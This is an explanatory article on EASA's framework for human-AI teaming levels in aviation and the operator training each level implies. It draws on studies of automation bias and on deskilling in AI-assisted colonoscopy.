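# Levels of human-AI teaming in safety-critical operations, and the operator training each one requires

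## The three teaming levels and where they are defined

Human-AI teaming is the division of work between a person and an AI system in the same operation. Regulators care about it most in safety-critical fields such as aviation, nuclear power, shipping, medicine and road transport, where an error can injure or kill people. Operators in these fields have worked alongside automation for decades. However, a conventional autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote, while a machine-learning system works from patterns it extracted from examples, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do. Whoever installs such a system must first decide how much of each operator's work it will take over and what training each operator needs to work with it.

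The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the EU, uses three teaming levels: none, cooperation and collaboration. At the level of none, the AI offers information or options and the operator does the rest, as when a system suggests a radio frequency and the pilot accepts or amends it. In cooperation, the AI carries out tasks to help the operator reach the operator's own goal, under a division of work that its designers fixed in advance. For example, an assistant might configure the aircraft for the approach after the pilot has decided on it. In collaboration, the operator and the AI pursue a shared goal and can change who does what during the operation. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot in ordinary language on an aircraft with a reduced crew.

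### The record that Objective CO-01 asks for

EASA lists the three levels together in one sentence of Concept Paper Issue 02, its March 2024 guidance for machine-learning applications. The paper consists mainly of numbered objectives for applicants, the companies and service providers that seek EASA's approval for a system. Under the first objective, CO-01, the applicant lists every end user it expects to interact with the system and states each one's role, responsibilities and expected expertise. The responsibilities include an "indication of the level of teaming", for which EASA offers the three levels as options. The expertise includes the applicant's assumptions about the person's training, qualifications and skills.

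An entry for the frequency tool might describe a pilot who selects the radio frequency with no teaming, holds a commercial licence, and has practised rejecting a wrong suggestion. The applicant records the training it assumes but does not have to deliver it. An airline or a training school usually does that.

EASA gives little guidance on filling in the record. It provides an "anticipated means of compliance", a description of how an applicant could satisfy an objective, for each of the objectives CO-02 to CO-06 but not for CO-01. Two applicants with similar systems could therefore satisfy CO-01 with very different levels of detail, one with a line about licences and the other with a list of skills.

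The end user is the person who works with the system during operations, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. EASA distinguishes end users from the engineers who build the system, the authorities who approve it, and the maintenance staff and accident investigators who later examine what it did. A system can have several end users, and each gets an entry. For example, if a tool proposes the spacing between landing aircraft, the controller who acts on the proposal and the supervisor who only watches the display may work with it in quite different ways.

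### Goals, tasks and who holds them

EASA distinguishes three things an operator and an AI could share, which are goals, high-level tasks and tasks. A goal is a higher-level purpose, set beforehand, that the team works toward. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks that serves a goal, described at the highest level at which the person and the AI interact. A task is any discrete and complete activity within that cluster.

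EASA illustrates the terms with a descent. The goal is to manage the flight profile, and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The AI handles speed, using the airbrakes and throttle, while the pilot handles trim and attitude (the aircraft's orientation in the air). Either party can hold a given task, but never both at once, and a task can pass from the pilot to the AI. For both cooperation and collaboration, EASA also requires that the end user can intervene in what the AI does. The pilot must therefore know to leave the throttle alone while the AI has it, and how to take it back.

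The allocation scheme is the whole set of tasks that either party could hold, and the allocation pattern is the set that the AI holds at a particular time. EASA gives the example of an AI system that manages altitude. Its scheme might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending or retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot, and setting thrust. The system has no access to anything else on the aircraft. The scheme stays the same in cruise and initial climb, but the pattern changes. In cruise, the AI monitors and manages speed to hold altitude. In the initial climb, the pattern may include flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed. The example is a little loose here, because ailerons control roll and the scheme is confined to altitude.

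EASA treats the scheme as fixed in both cooperation and collaboration, but the pattern is predefined in cooperation and dynamic in collaboration. A change of pattern between climb and cruise therefore does not by itself make the system collaborative. A cooperative system could presumably follow a different pattern in each phase if its designers had specified both patterns and the switch between them in advance. EASA refers to a predefined pattern in the singular, but its definition does not exclude having one for each phase of flight. The altitude system would become collaborative if the pilot and the AI could rearrange the tasks on the spot, for example when a warning light came on and the pilot wanted to hand over more of the flying.

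The difference matters greatly for training. A pilot can learn predefined patterns from a table before the flight, but has to keep track of a dynamic pattern while flying because it depends on what the two parties have just agreed. EASA accordingly says that in collaboration the parties must be able to share situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) and that communication between them is essential. Its account of cooperation requires neither, though the AI does give the operator feedback on what it has decided or done. EASA adds that an AI system has only a "situation representation", not awareness in the human sense, and that it writes "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading.

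### Four functions and the sharing of authority

EASA's definitions of the levels are also based on older research into automation. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that matches four stages of human information processing to functions a machine can perform. EASA uses all four functions. Information acquisition is sensing and registering data. Information analysis is cognitive work on those data, such as holding them in working memory and drawing inferences. Decision-making is selecting one of several options, and action implementation is carrying out the choice. On a landing approach, these would be picking out the runway in a camera image, working out where the aircraft is relative to it, choosing between landing and going around, and moving the controls. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from low to high, so a system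 may do nearly all of the sensing and none of the deciding.

In the HARVIS research project, Javier Nuñez and colleagues (2019) used this scheme to separate functions in which automation supports the person from functions that the system performs automatically. EASA then graded the automatic functions by the hold that the end user keeps over them. The measure is authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval. There are four grades:

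- **Directed.** The end user can cross-check every decision of the AI and intervene in every action. This is full authority.
- **Supervised.** The end user can still intervene in every action, but the AI takes some decisions and carries them out in relative independence, while both parties keep a shared picture of the situation. This is partial authority.
- **Safeguarded.** The end user oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, on the strength of an alert. This is limited authority.
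- **Non-supervised.** No end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

EASA's table of AI levels combines these grades with the four functions. The last column below is an addition showing the teaming levels beside EASA's entries.

| AI level | Function allocated to the system | Authority of the end user | Teaming level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full | None (inferred) |
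| 1B, human assistance | Support for decision-making | Full | None (inferred) |
| 2A, cooperation | Directed decisions, automatic action | Full | Cooperation |
| 2B, collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial | Collaboration |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting | Outside the scope of Issue 02 |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable | No end user |

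The authority column lists "full" for 1A, 1B and 2A, so authority does not distinguish an advisory system from a cooperative one. They differ in who carries out the action. At Level 1 the end user decides and, in EASA's general account, also acts, while at Level 2A the system acts. A 2A system may also make a decision, such as continuing an automatic landing at the height where the crew must either land or go around, but the pilot can check that decision and go around anyway. Authority begins to shift to the AI only at 2B, where the AI may decide some matters without asking.

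An operator who moves from no teaming to cooperation hands over some tasks to the machine, and one who moves on to collaboration hands over some decisions, so the three levels do not form a single scale. Training for the first change mostly teaches operators to monitor a machine at work, which may not prepare them for the second.

EASA holds the end user accountable for the operation throughout Level 2, and expects to rethink accountability only for Level 3, where the system receives full authority. A pilot in collaboration is therefore accountable for decisions that the AI was free to make without approval. As a safeguard, the pilot keeps full oversight and can intervene, but this depends on the pilot noticing in time that an intervention is necessary.

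An AI level describes a system, while a teaming level describes one person's work with that system. A system takes the highest AI level that it reaches in any of its functions, and this level does not change in operation. Objective CO-01 does not require the same teaming entry for every end user. An applicant could class a virtual co-pilot as 2B, record collaboration for the pilot who flies with it, and record none for a second end user who only reads its forecasts.

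### What "none" means

EASA explains cooperation and collaboration at some length, but it does not define "none" in the objective, its account of human-AI teaming or its rules for classifying systems. Readers therefore have to infer its meaning.

"None" almost certainly means Level 1, where the AI informs or advises and the person decides. It cannot mean that the person has no contact with the AI, because CO-01 covers only end users who interact with it. EASA describes teaming as cooperation and collaboration and ties those two terms to Levels 2A and 2B, which leaves only Level 1 for an end user who interacts with the AI without teaming.

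EASA's guidance leaves some cases unclear. It states that the end user carries out all actions at Level 1, but a note elsewhere allows a Level 1 system to carry out some actions automatically, depending on the concept of operations (the document that describes who uses the system, for what and within which limits). The teaming entry for an operator whose system acts but never decides could plausibly be either "none" or "cooperation". Where the AI level is in doubt, EASA tells applicants to assume the higher one, but it does not extend that advice to the teaming entry. A Level 3A operator is harder to classify. EASA's example is someone who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. This person does not cooperate or collaborate with the drones in EASA's sense, yet "none" would put them in the same category as a pilot who makes every decision. Issue 02 covers only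 Levels 1 and 2, so the question did not arise there.

### The standing of the texts

Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, states explicitly that it is not definitive or detailed guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. The objectives can still affect an individual project, because EASA may refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to settle a technical question with one applicant. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, wrote in the foreword to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that existing rules do not cover.

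Issue 02 is also narrow in scope. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but only in models that the developer freezes before approval. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and models that keep learning in service. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept only applications that keep machine-learning components out of the most demanding assurance classes, which cover software whose failure would have the gravest effects. A virtual co-pilot could well need components in those classes. If so, EASA has defined full collaboration well before it is ready to approve it.

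EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its first AI Roadmap in February 2020. It published a concept paper covering only Level 1 in December 2021, and released a draft that added Level 2 for consultation in February 2023. The final text, Issue 02, came out on 6 March 2024, according to *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia. In this second concept paper, EASA split Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration.

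Binding rules are to come from EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742. *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* bases the work on Issue 02 and divides it into four subtasks: a general framework that responds to the EU's AI Act, generic means of compliance and guidance for that framework, adaptations for the aviation domains named in the Act, and adaptations for other domains such as aerodromes. The regulations EASA intends to amend include those on aircrew and on air traffic controller licensing, and the listed affected parties include training organisations. The amended rules could one day include a legal requirement that applies to the training assumptions an applicant records under CO-01, but the terms of reference do not yet cover what an operator would have to learn.

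The task has produced one proposal so far, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published for public consultation on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported at the time that a second notice would follow in 2026 and incorporate the generic framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* (Halldale) says the comment period ended in February 2026, while *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) says March. An extension would explain the difference.

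Ryan wrote on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first notice and that the second notice had not come out. The second does not appear to have come out since, so the domain-specific rules, which matter most for pilots and controllers, are unpublished and may not have been written.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August, and said it expects this to be the last concept paper under the current Roadmap (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI (systems that reason over explicit rules and facts) and to Level 3, including operations in which the end user is remote or absent. EASA was still calling it "Proposed Issue 03" in September and does not seem to have published a final version since.

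### How the wording has shifted

Issue 02 calls Level 2 as a whole "human-AI teaming", but the newer texts use the term less. Even when describing Issue 02, EASA's June 2026 announcement labels Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration". In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators three months later, EASA (2026) writes "cooperation or collaboration". That paper still credits Issue 02 with the concept of human-AI teaming, so the agency has not rejected the term.

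The September paper also has a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct contact with an end user or any link to a decision. EASA attributes these four levels to its Roadmap, but in Issue 02 it counted three levels in the same Roadmap. The addition changes little in the teaming record, because a Level 0 system has no end user in direct contact with it to enter under CO-01, and "none" is still the word for people who use a Level 1 system.

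Proposed Issue 03 may also narrow the meaning of "teaming", which would be a larger change. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarizes the document's opening chapters, describes 2B as collaboration, "also called human-AI teaming", and uses no such phrase for 2A. If that reflects EASA's own text, cooperation no longer counts as teaming, and CO-01's three "levels of teaming" would need another name. This is unverified, and EASA's announcement and September paper fit equally well with a simple change of label for Level 2.

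The definitions themselves seem unchanged. In the same blog post, the AI helps the operator toward the operator's own goal at Level 2A, and the two share a goal, situation awareness and communication at Level 2B, as in Issue 02. For comparing documents from before and after June 2026, "cooperation" and "collaboration" are safer terms than "teaming".

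## No teaming: the AI informs or advises and the operator decides

When an operator's entry reads "none", the AI always gathers or analyses data first, a display then shows a result or a proposal, and the operator decides and then acts. The radio tool from the previous section goes through this sequence in a few seconds. An air traffic controller tells the crew by voice to change frequency. The application recognises the digits and displays them, and the pilot checks them and accepts or amends the entry before the radio changes. In the simple version, the pilot then tunes the radio by hand. In another version, the avionics (the aircraft's electronics) receive the frequency once the pilot has accepted it. EASA would assess that version further, looking at the pilot's check and at the integrity and security of the data.

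EASA expects the tool to reduce workload, or to help the pilot confirm a frequency when the audio is poor. It also lists complacency and over-reliance as a risk. The benefit and the risk are closely linked because the pilot checks the tool by comparing the display with what he or she heard. This is easy on a clear channel, where the tool adds little, but on a noisy one the pilot may have caught only half of the digits, and the displayed number is then the best evidence in the cockpit. The pilot can still ask the controller to repeat the frequency, but little prompts that request after a year without a wrong suggestion.

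### Information at 1A, options at 1B

Level 1A covers AI that augments the information a person receives, whether by sorting incoming data, combining sources or predicting what comes next. EASA's examples are a display that helps pilots detect nearby traffic and a conflict probe for controllers. The probe analyses an aircraft's climb profile when the controller checks the intermediate levels of a climb instruction. Both systems provide information about the situation, and the operator decides how to respond.

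At Level 1B, the system suggests what the operator might do. It may offer several courses of action or, like the radio tool, a single entry. The climb prediction is technically more ambitious than the radio tool, but it remains at Level 1A.

The difference between 1A and 1B is clearer in a diversion, when a destination airport closes and the crew has to choose another. A 1A system might forecast the weather at each candidate and leave the comparison to the crew. A 1B system, which EASA calls a "cognitive assistant", proposes the best diversion. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) mentions a prototype that determines safe alternate airports when severe weather sets in. A crew using a 1B system judges a comparison that the system has already made, and may never consider an airport it left out. EASA still counts a system as 1B if it presents only a subset of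 the alternatives.

The line between informing and advising is not sharp, because sorting information also influences the operator's decision. A controller who always reads the top of a sorted list first is receiving something close to advice.

### Why EASA asks for explanations only from 1B

EASA expects no change in how people interact with systems at Level 1A, so its guidance refers applicants to existing rules for interface design, such as CS 25.1302, the certification specification for the flight decks of large aeroplanes. That specification requires a usable flight deck whose design does not provoke crew errors and lets the crew manage any errors they make. EASA sees no need for additional explanations, since people use an improved traffic display, for example, in the same way as the old one.

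The instruction to use the existing rules is firmer for suppliers of cockpit equipment than for suppliers of air traffic controllers' tools, such as conflict probes. According to EASA, the EU's air traffic management rules contain no human-factors requirements for equipment design. EASA refers applicants to assessment methods from the SESAR research programme and from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

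At 1B, EASA expects a "medium change". The operator still decides, but now needs grounds for accepting or refusing a proposal. *Human Factors Requirements* gives the reason. The calculations behind machine-learning advice can be opaque to pilots, and no amount of theoretical training will let them follow the system's reasoning unless the system explains it. The paper concludes that pilots will reject the advice unless they come to trust it. They might also accept advice they cannot judge, which is arguably worse.

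Level 1A systems can be opaque too, however. A learned prediction of a climb rate is just as hard to follow as a learned ranking of airports, and a controller who relies on a wrong prediction sees no proposal that might raise suspicion. EASA's distinction between the two levels makes sense as a rule about interfaces, but it would be a mistake to apply it to training.

### What an explanation contains

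EASA calls the explanations given to operators "operational explainability" and treats separately what engineers and accident investigators need to know about a model. The applicant first decides how much explanation is needed for each output that matters to the operator's task. The explanation must be clear, unambiguous and relevant. EASA considers it relevant if the operator can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA also gives an initial list of what an explanation might contain, which the right-hand column below applies to an imaginary diversion adviser.

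| Element in EASA's list | What a diversion adviser could show |
|---|---|
| The underlying goal | Land before the storm reaches the area, with the fuel reserve intact |
| The assumptions and context of the system's training | Past diversions in Europe, few of them in winter |
| The usual way of reasoning | Weather counts most, then runway length, then distance |
| The contextual elements it used in this case | Strong crosswind at the nearest airport, one runway closed at the second |
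| Strategic trade-offs | Twelve more minutes of flight in exchange for a longer runway |
| The sources of the data | The airport's own weather report, not the onboard radar |

The last row matters most when there are two pilots. Weather sources can give different values, and EASA considers it fundamental that both pilots use the same data.

All six rows at once would be too much for a crew that is short of time. EASA therefore asks the applicant to define a "level of abstraction", meaning how much detail the explanation gives. A novice may need more detailed reasons than an experienced operator to follow a proposal. The explanation should be short enough to absorb when time is critical, and it can be more detailed when workload is low. The designer can set a default level of detail, the operator can choose it beforehand, or the system can adapt it to the context within limits fixed in the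 design.

EASA also suggests that an operator who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation, while one who does not might ask for more. This plausibly describes how people behave, but it is a risky design rule because a trusting operator is more likely to accept a wrong proposal, and a less detailed explanation removes one of the few things that could raise a doubt. EASA recognises elsewhere that explanations should not always build trust, since one that warns of a malfunction will lower it.

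EASA distinguishes what operators learn about the system in training, which it calls latent explainability, from explanations given during the operation. Explanations during the operation can come before, during or after a decision, but EASA wants them beforehand if the outcome affects the conduct of the operation, so that the crew isn't startled. In EASA's example, a system that can lower the landing gear has to inform the crew first because the gear changes the aircraft's performance. That system acts, so it belongs to a higher level than 1B. When a system only advises, its explanation has to arrive before the operator decides, since reasons for a diversion are of little use once the crew has turned toward another airport. Operators should also be able to request an explanation, or more detail, when they need it.

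When a situation is time-critical, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation, which can follow later. This is sensible, but it means crews under the greatest pressure will receive advice with the least explanation and will have to judge it from what they already know.

An explanation can also be wrong. EASA requires applicants to ensure that explanations are valid but, unlike for most of the other attributes, offers no way to show that they are. The best example in its guidance is a prototype landing aid that finds the runway in a camera image. Its display enlarges the runway and marks the corners where the system has located them. The explanation works because a pilot can see at a glance whether the corners are in the right place, and if they are, the guidance will be accurate. The prototype also estimates its uncertainty, and disables its output when that is high or when the image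 is unlike the training data. The radio tool could let users check its output by replaying the controller's words.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own judgement and search for information. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, such as tuning the frequency that the tool recognised incorrectly. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the aid did not flag it, such as an aircraft the traffic display failed to highlight. Commission errors are the more obvious danger at 1B and omission errors at 1A, though both can happen at either level.

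In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, the aided students responded to it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working alone. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although they knew from their training that the gauges were always right. The participants were not pilots, so the percentages do not transfer to a cockpit, but the comparison with an unaided group is still valuable because many later studies lack one.

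Wrong advice can also mislead trained professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion, with a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

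General warnings may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73.3% on average and the other 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, part of the gap is help that the first group did not get. The training may well have narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the trial had no untrained group to measure its effect.

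### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

These experiments concern decisions made with an aid. Routine use of an aid may also change how people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in ordinary clinical practice in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the live image, and the doctor decides what they are and whether to remove them. This would probably be a 1A system by EASA's definitions, because the marks add to what the doctor sees without proposing a course of action.

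Four Polish centres introduced the AI at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

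The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with fewer later cancers. In unaided examinations, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after the AI was introduced. Examinations with the AI had a rate of 25.3%, which was higher than in unaided examinations during the same months but no higher than before the AI was introduced.

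The decline was in how often the doctors found any adenoma at all. The number of advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) per examination was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in advanced adenomas.

The study's main weakness is its before-and-after design, because other things changed along with the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The second group of patients was younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much rarer in younger people. The statistical adjustment for age only separates patients under 60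 from those over 60. The study also has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so it cannot rule out that busier doctors worked faster.

The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have been about 26%, so they account for roughly two thirds of the decline. The women started with a higher rate than the men, and the two centres with the largest drops also started with higher rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the fall at those centres could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

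One of their own arguments also counts against the word "deskilling" in the title. They argue that the doctors' skills didn't drift for other reasons, because the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a short period. If that is true, three months with an AI is unlikely to have destroyed those skills either. A change in attention fits better and is close to their own explanation, that doctors who come to rely on the AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

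### Replies and later evidence

The journal published several letters in December 2025. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, a failure of judgement in the moment, from what they call skill reallocation. Skill reallocation happens over months, as people practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. For example, a doctor might watch each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They read the eye-tracking result as doctors waiting for the AI's marks when they should be searching systematically, and fear that trainees may never learn to search well.

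In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. They also repeated the suggestion that randomised trials may exaggerate the AI's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group often use the AI on other days, which could weaken their unaided work.

Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The study compared 269 doctors at 42 facilities that received AI detection devices with 547 doctors at 97 control facilities. Adenoma detection rose with the AI regardless of the doctor's skill. If the control facilities had no such devices, the gain cannot be due to AI use having weakened the control doctors' skills. The result concerns work with the AI, so it does not affect the Polish finding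 about work without it.

Okumura and colleagues tested that finding more directly at a single centre and did not reproduce it. They followed endoscopists for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. An editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), reports that unaided detection did not worsen after the AI was introduced. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations improved even without the AI, and those below 25% neither improved nor declined. The editorial notes that the team included developers of the AI system and that none of the doctors were beginners. It also mistakenly describes the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

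The two studies' results differ most for the strongest doctors. The Polish centres with the best initial rates declined the most, while the best detectors in Okumura's study improved. Okumura's three-year study is a better test of lasting deskilling than the three-month Polish one, but its evidence is limited because it covered one centre and had developers on the team. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal, which seems right.

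There is less evidence on beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists who had trained with AI and those who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group had better quality measures, but the study included only six endoscopists, too few to settle whether learners should start with the AI on.

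The colonoscopy evidence matters for the teaming record even if the effect turns out to be small. The AI in these studies only marks places on an image, which is about as little as an AI can do for an operator. It is disputed whether this changed the doctors' unaided work, but nobody can now assume that it did not, so an applicant who writes "none" under CO-01 should not conclude that the operator's existing training is sufficient.

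### Training with an aid that makes mistakes

The standard training method for this level is to let people experience the aid's errors before they meet them at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 participants in a process-control simulation. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and participants could check each diagnosis by viewing the underlying readings. All participants heard that the aid might fail, but only one group saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers then measured how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting the aid's advice.

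Participants generally checked the aid's diagnoses less than they needed to. Those who had experienced the aid's errors in training were less complacent. They checked significantly more than those who had only heard about the errors, but still not everything. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis in the test, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. The study group was small.

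Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people for three and a half hours with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses, or prone to missing faults. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during this test session, but people who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid misdiagnosed one. A course that shows a pilot the radio tool failing to pick up a frequency may therefore do little to prepare the pilot for the tool displaying a wrong one.

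Checking can fail as well. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that some people followed wrong advice because they had not looked at the contradicting information. Others had looked but discounted it or not taken it in. Telling operators to "always cross-check" addresses only the failure to look.

All of this comes from laboratory simulations over hours or days. It is still unclear how often a working controller would need to meet a planted error to stay alert after years with a reliable aid. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori mention a different approach called "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves at a set point in the task. With the diversion adviser, for example, the crew could name its preferred airport before the proposal appears.

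### What the operator must be able to do

EASA wrote in its September 2026 conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. At this level the operator is the only safeguard against acting on a wrong output, so whoever fills in the record has to state what makes the operator a good safeguard.

The operator has to be able to make the judgement unaided, whether that means understanding radio transmissions by ear, choosing an alternate airport from the weather reports or finding a polyp. Otherwise they have nothing to compare the advice with. van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without the AI. Separate audits are needed because a good AI can raise the combined figure while the operator's unaided skill declines. The related problem of declining manual flying skills in cockpits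 belongs with systems that do the flying.

Operators must also be able to check advice against the raw data. That takes access to the data, enough time, and an idea of what the data should show if the advice is right. A pilot who expects a strong crosswind at the rejected airport will notice when the weather report shows a light breeze, but a pilot who opens the report without that expectation may not. Sometimes the only independent source is another person, as when the pilot asks the controller to repeat the frequency.

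Finally, the operator needs to know where the AI is weak. EASA requires training to include procedures for when the system reports low confidence or conditions outside its design limits. Some weaknesses trigger no such report. According to Levartovsky and Kopylov, current colonoscopy devices do not warn a doctor who has left part of the bowel wall unexposed or withdrawn the camera too quickly, and an AI cannot mark a growth that the camera never showed. They want trainees to have specific modules on serrated polyps, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The equivalent for the radio tool would be a list of the accents, digit pairs and noise levels at which it most often gets the number wrong, so that the pilot knows when to ask for a repeat even when the display shows no uncertainty.

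## Cooperation: the AI carries out tasks under a fixed division of work

If a pilot ignores advice from a Level 1B system, the aircraft stays as it was. A Level 2A system also carries out part of the work, so a pilot who does nothing usually allows it to go ahead. EASA's guidance does not describe its approach assistant in detail, but a flight with one might go as follows.

Before an aircraft enters service, its designers decide that the AI assistant will control the flaps and gear on every approach, while the pilot controls the flight path and speed. The pilot decides to begin an approach, and the assistant works only towards the pilot's goal of landing. As the aircraft slows, the assistant extends the flaps one stage at a time, and a display shows each new setting. The pilot checks that the setting is the correct one for the aircraft's speed, and can stop the extension or take back control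 of the flap lever.

EASA's term for this grade of authority, "directed", covers two arrangements that require different things of the pilot. With the approach assistant, the pilot has already made the decision and only has to check that the system is carrying it out. In an automatic landing, the system may itself decide to continue, and the pilot has to judge that decision. Both arrangements are Level 2A, and the label "cooperation" in the teaming record does not distinguish them.

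Under directed authority, the operator can check every decision but has no duty to do so, and this causes most of the difficulties at this level.

### Why the two parties need little conversation

Cooperation does not require shared situation awareness or rich communication because the designers have already fixed the division of work. For example, the pilot knows before take-off that the assistant will set the flaps on every approach. The assistant needs the aircraft's speed and height, but it does not need to work out what the pilot intends or whether the pilot is overloaded, because neither would change what it does. It needs those abilities only when it and the pilot can redivide the work during the flight, as in collaboration.

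The timing of the system's feedback to the operator depends on how soon the action will affect the operation. Under EASA's guidance, the more the information concerns short-term tactics, the more it belongs before the action, while strategic information with a long-term effect can come during it. On that principle, the approach assistant should announce a flap movement before making it, since the aircraft will handle differently within seconds.

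The pilot's own awareness remains just as important. EASA expects operators to become less aware of the logic behind automatic decisions as AI systems gain authority. Even simple facts become harder to keep track of. When the assistant sets the flaps, for example, the pilot has to look at the setting instead of knowing it from having moved the lever.

### Objective HF-04 and the chance to veto

The main safeguard against an unnoticed error is the cross-check, which EASA covers in Objective HF-04. If the AI takes a decision that procedures require someone to validate, the system must be able to ask the operator to validate it. This follows the "two man rule" that crews and controllers already use, in which one person checks certain decisions or actions that another is about to take. According to EASA, the rule makes errors less likely and keeps the second person aware of what the first is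 doing.

For Level 2A, EASA requires feedback that is relevant and early enough for the operator to double-check or veto any decision or action. The time allowed must depend on how much information the operator has to absorb and how critical the action is. The operator must still understand the wider situation once the cross-checks are in place. The system should also use a channel that the operator has free. For example, a pilot listening to a controller would see the request on a display or feel it as a vibration, and a pilot looking out of the window would hear it.

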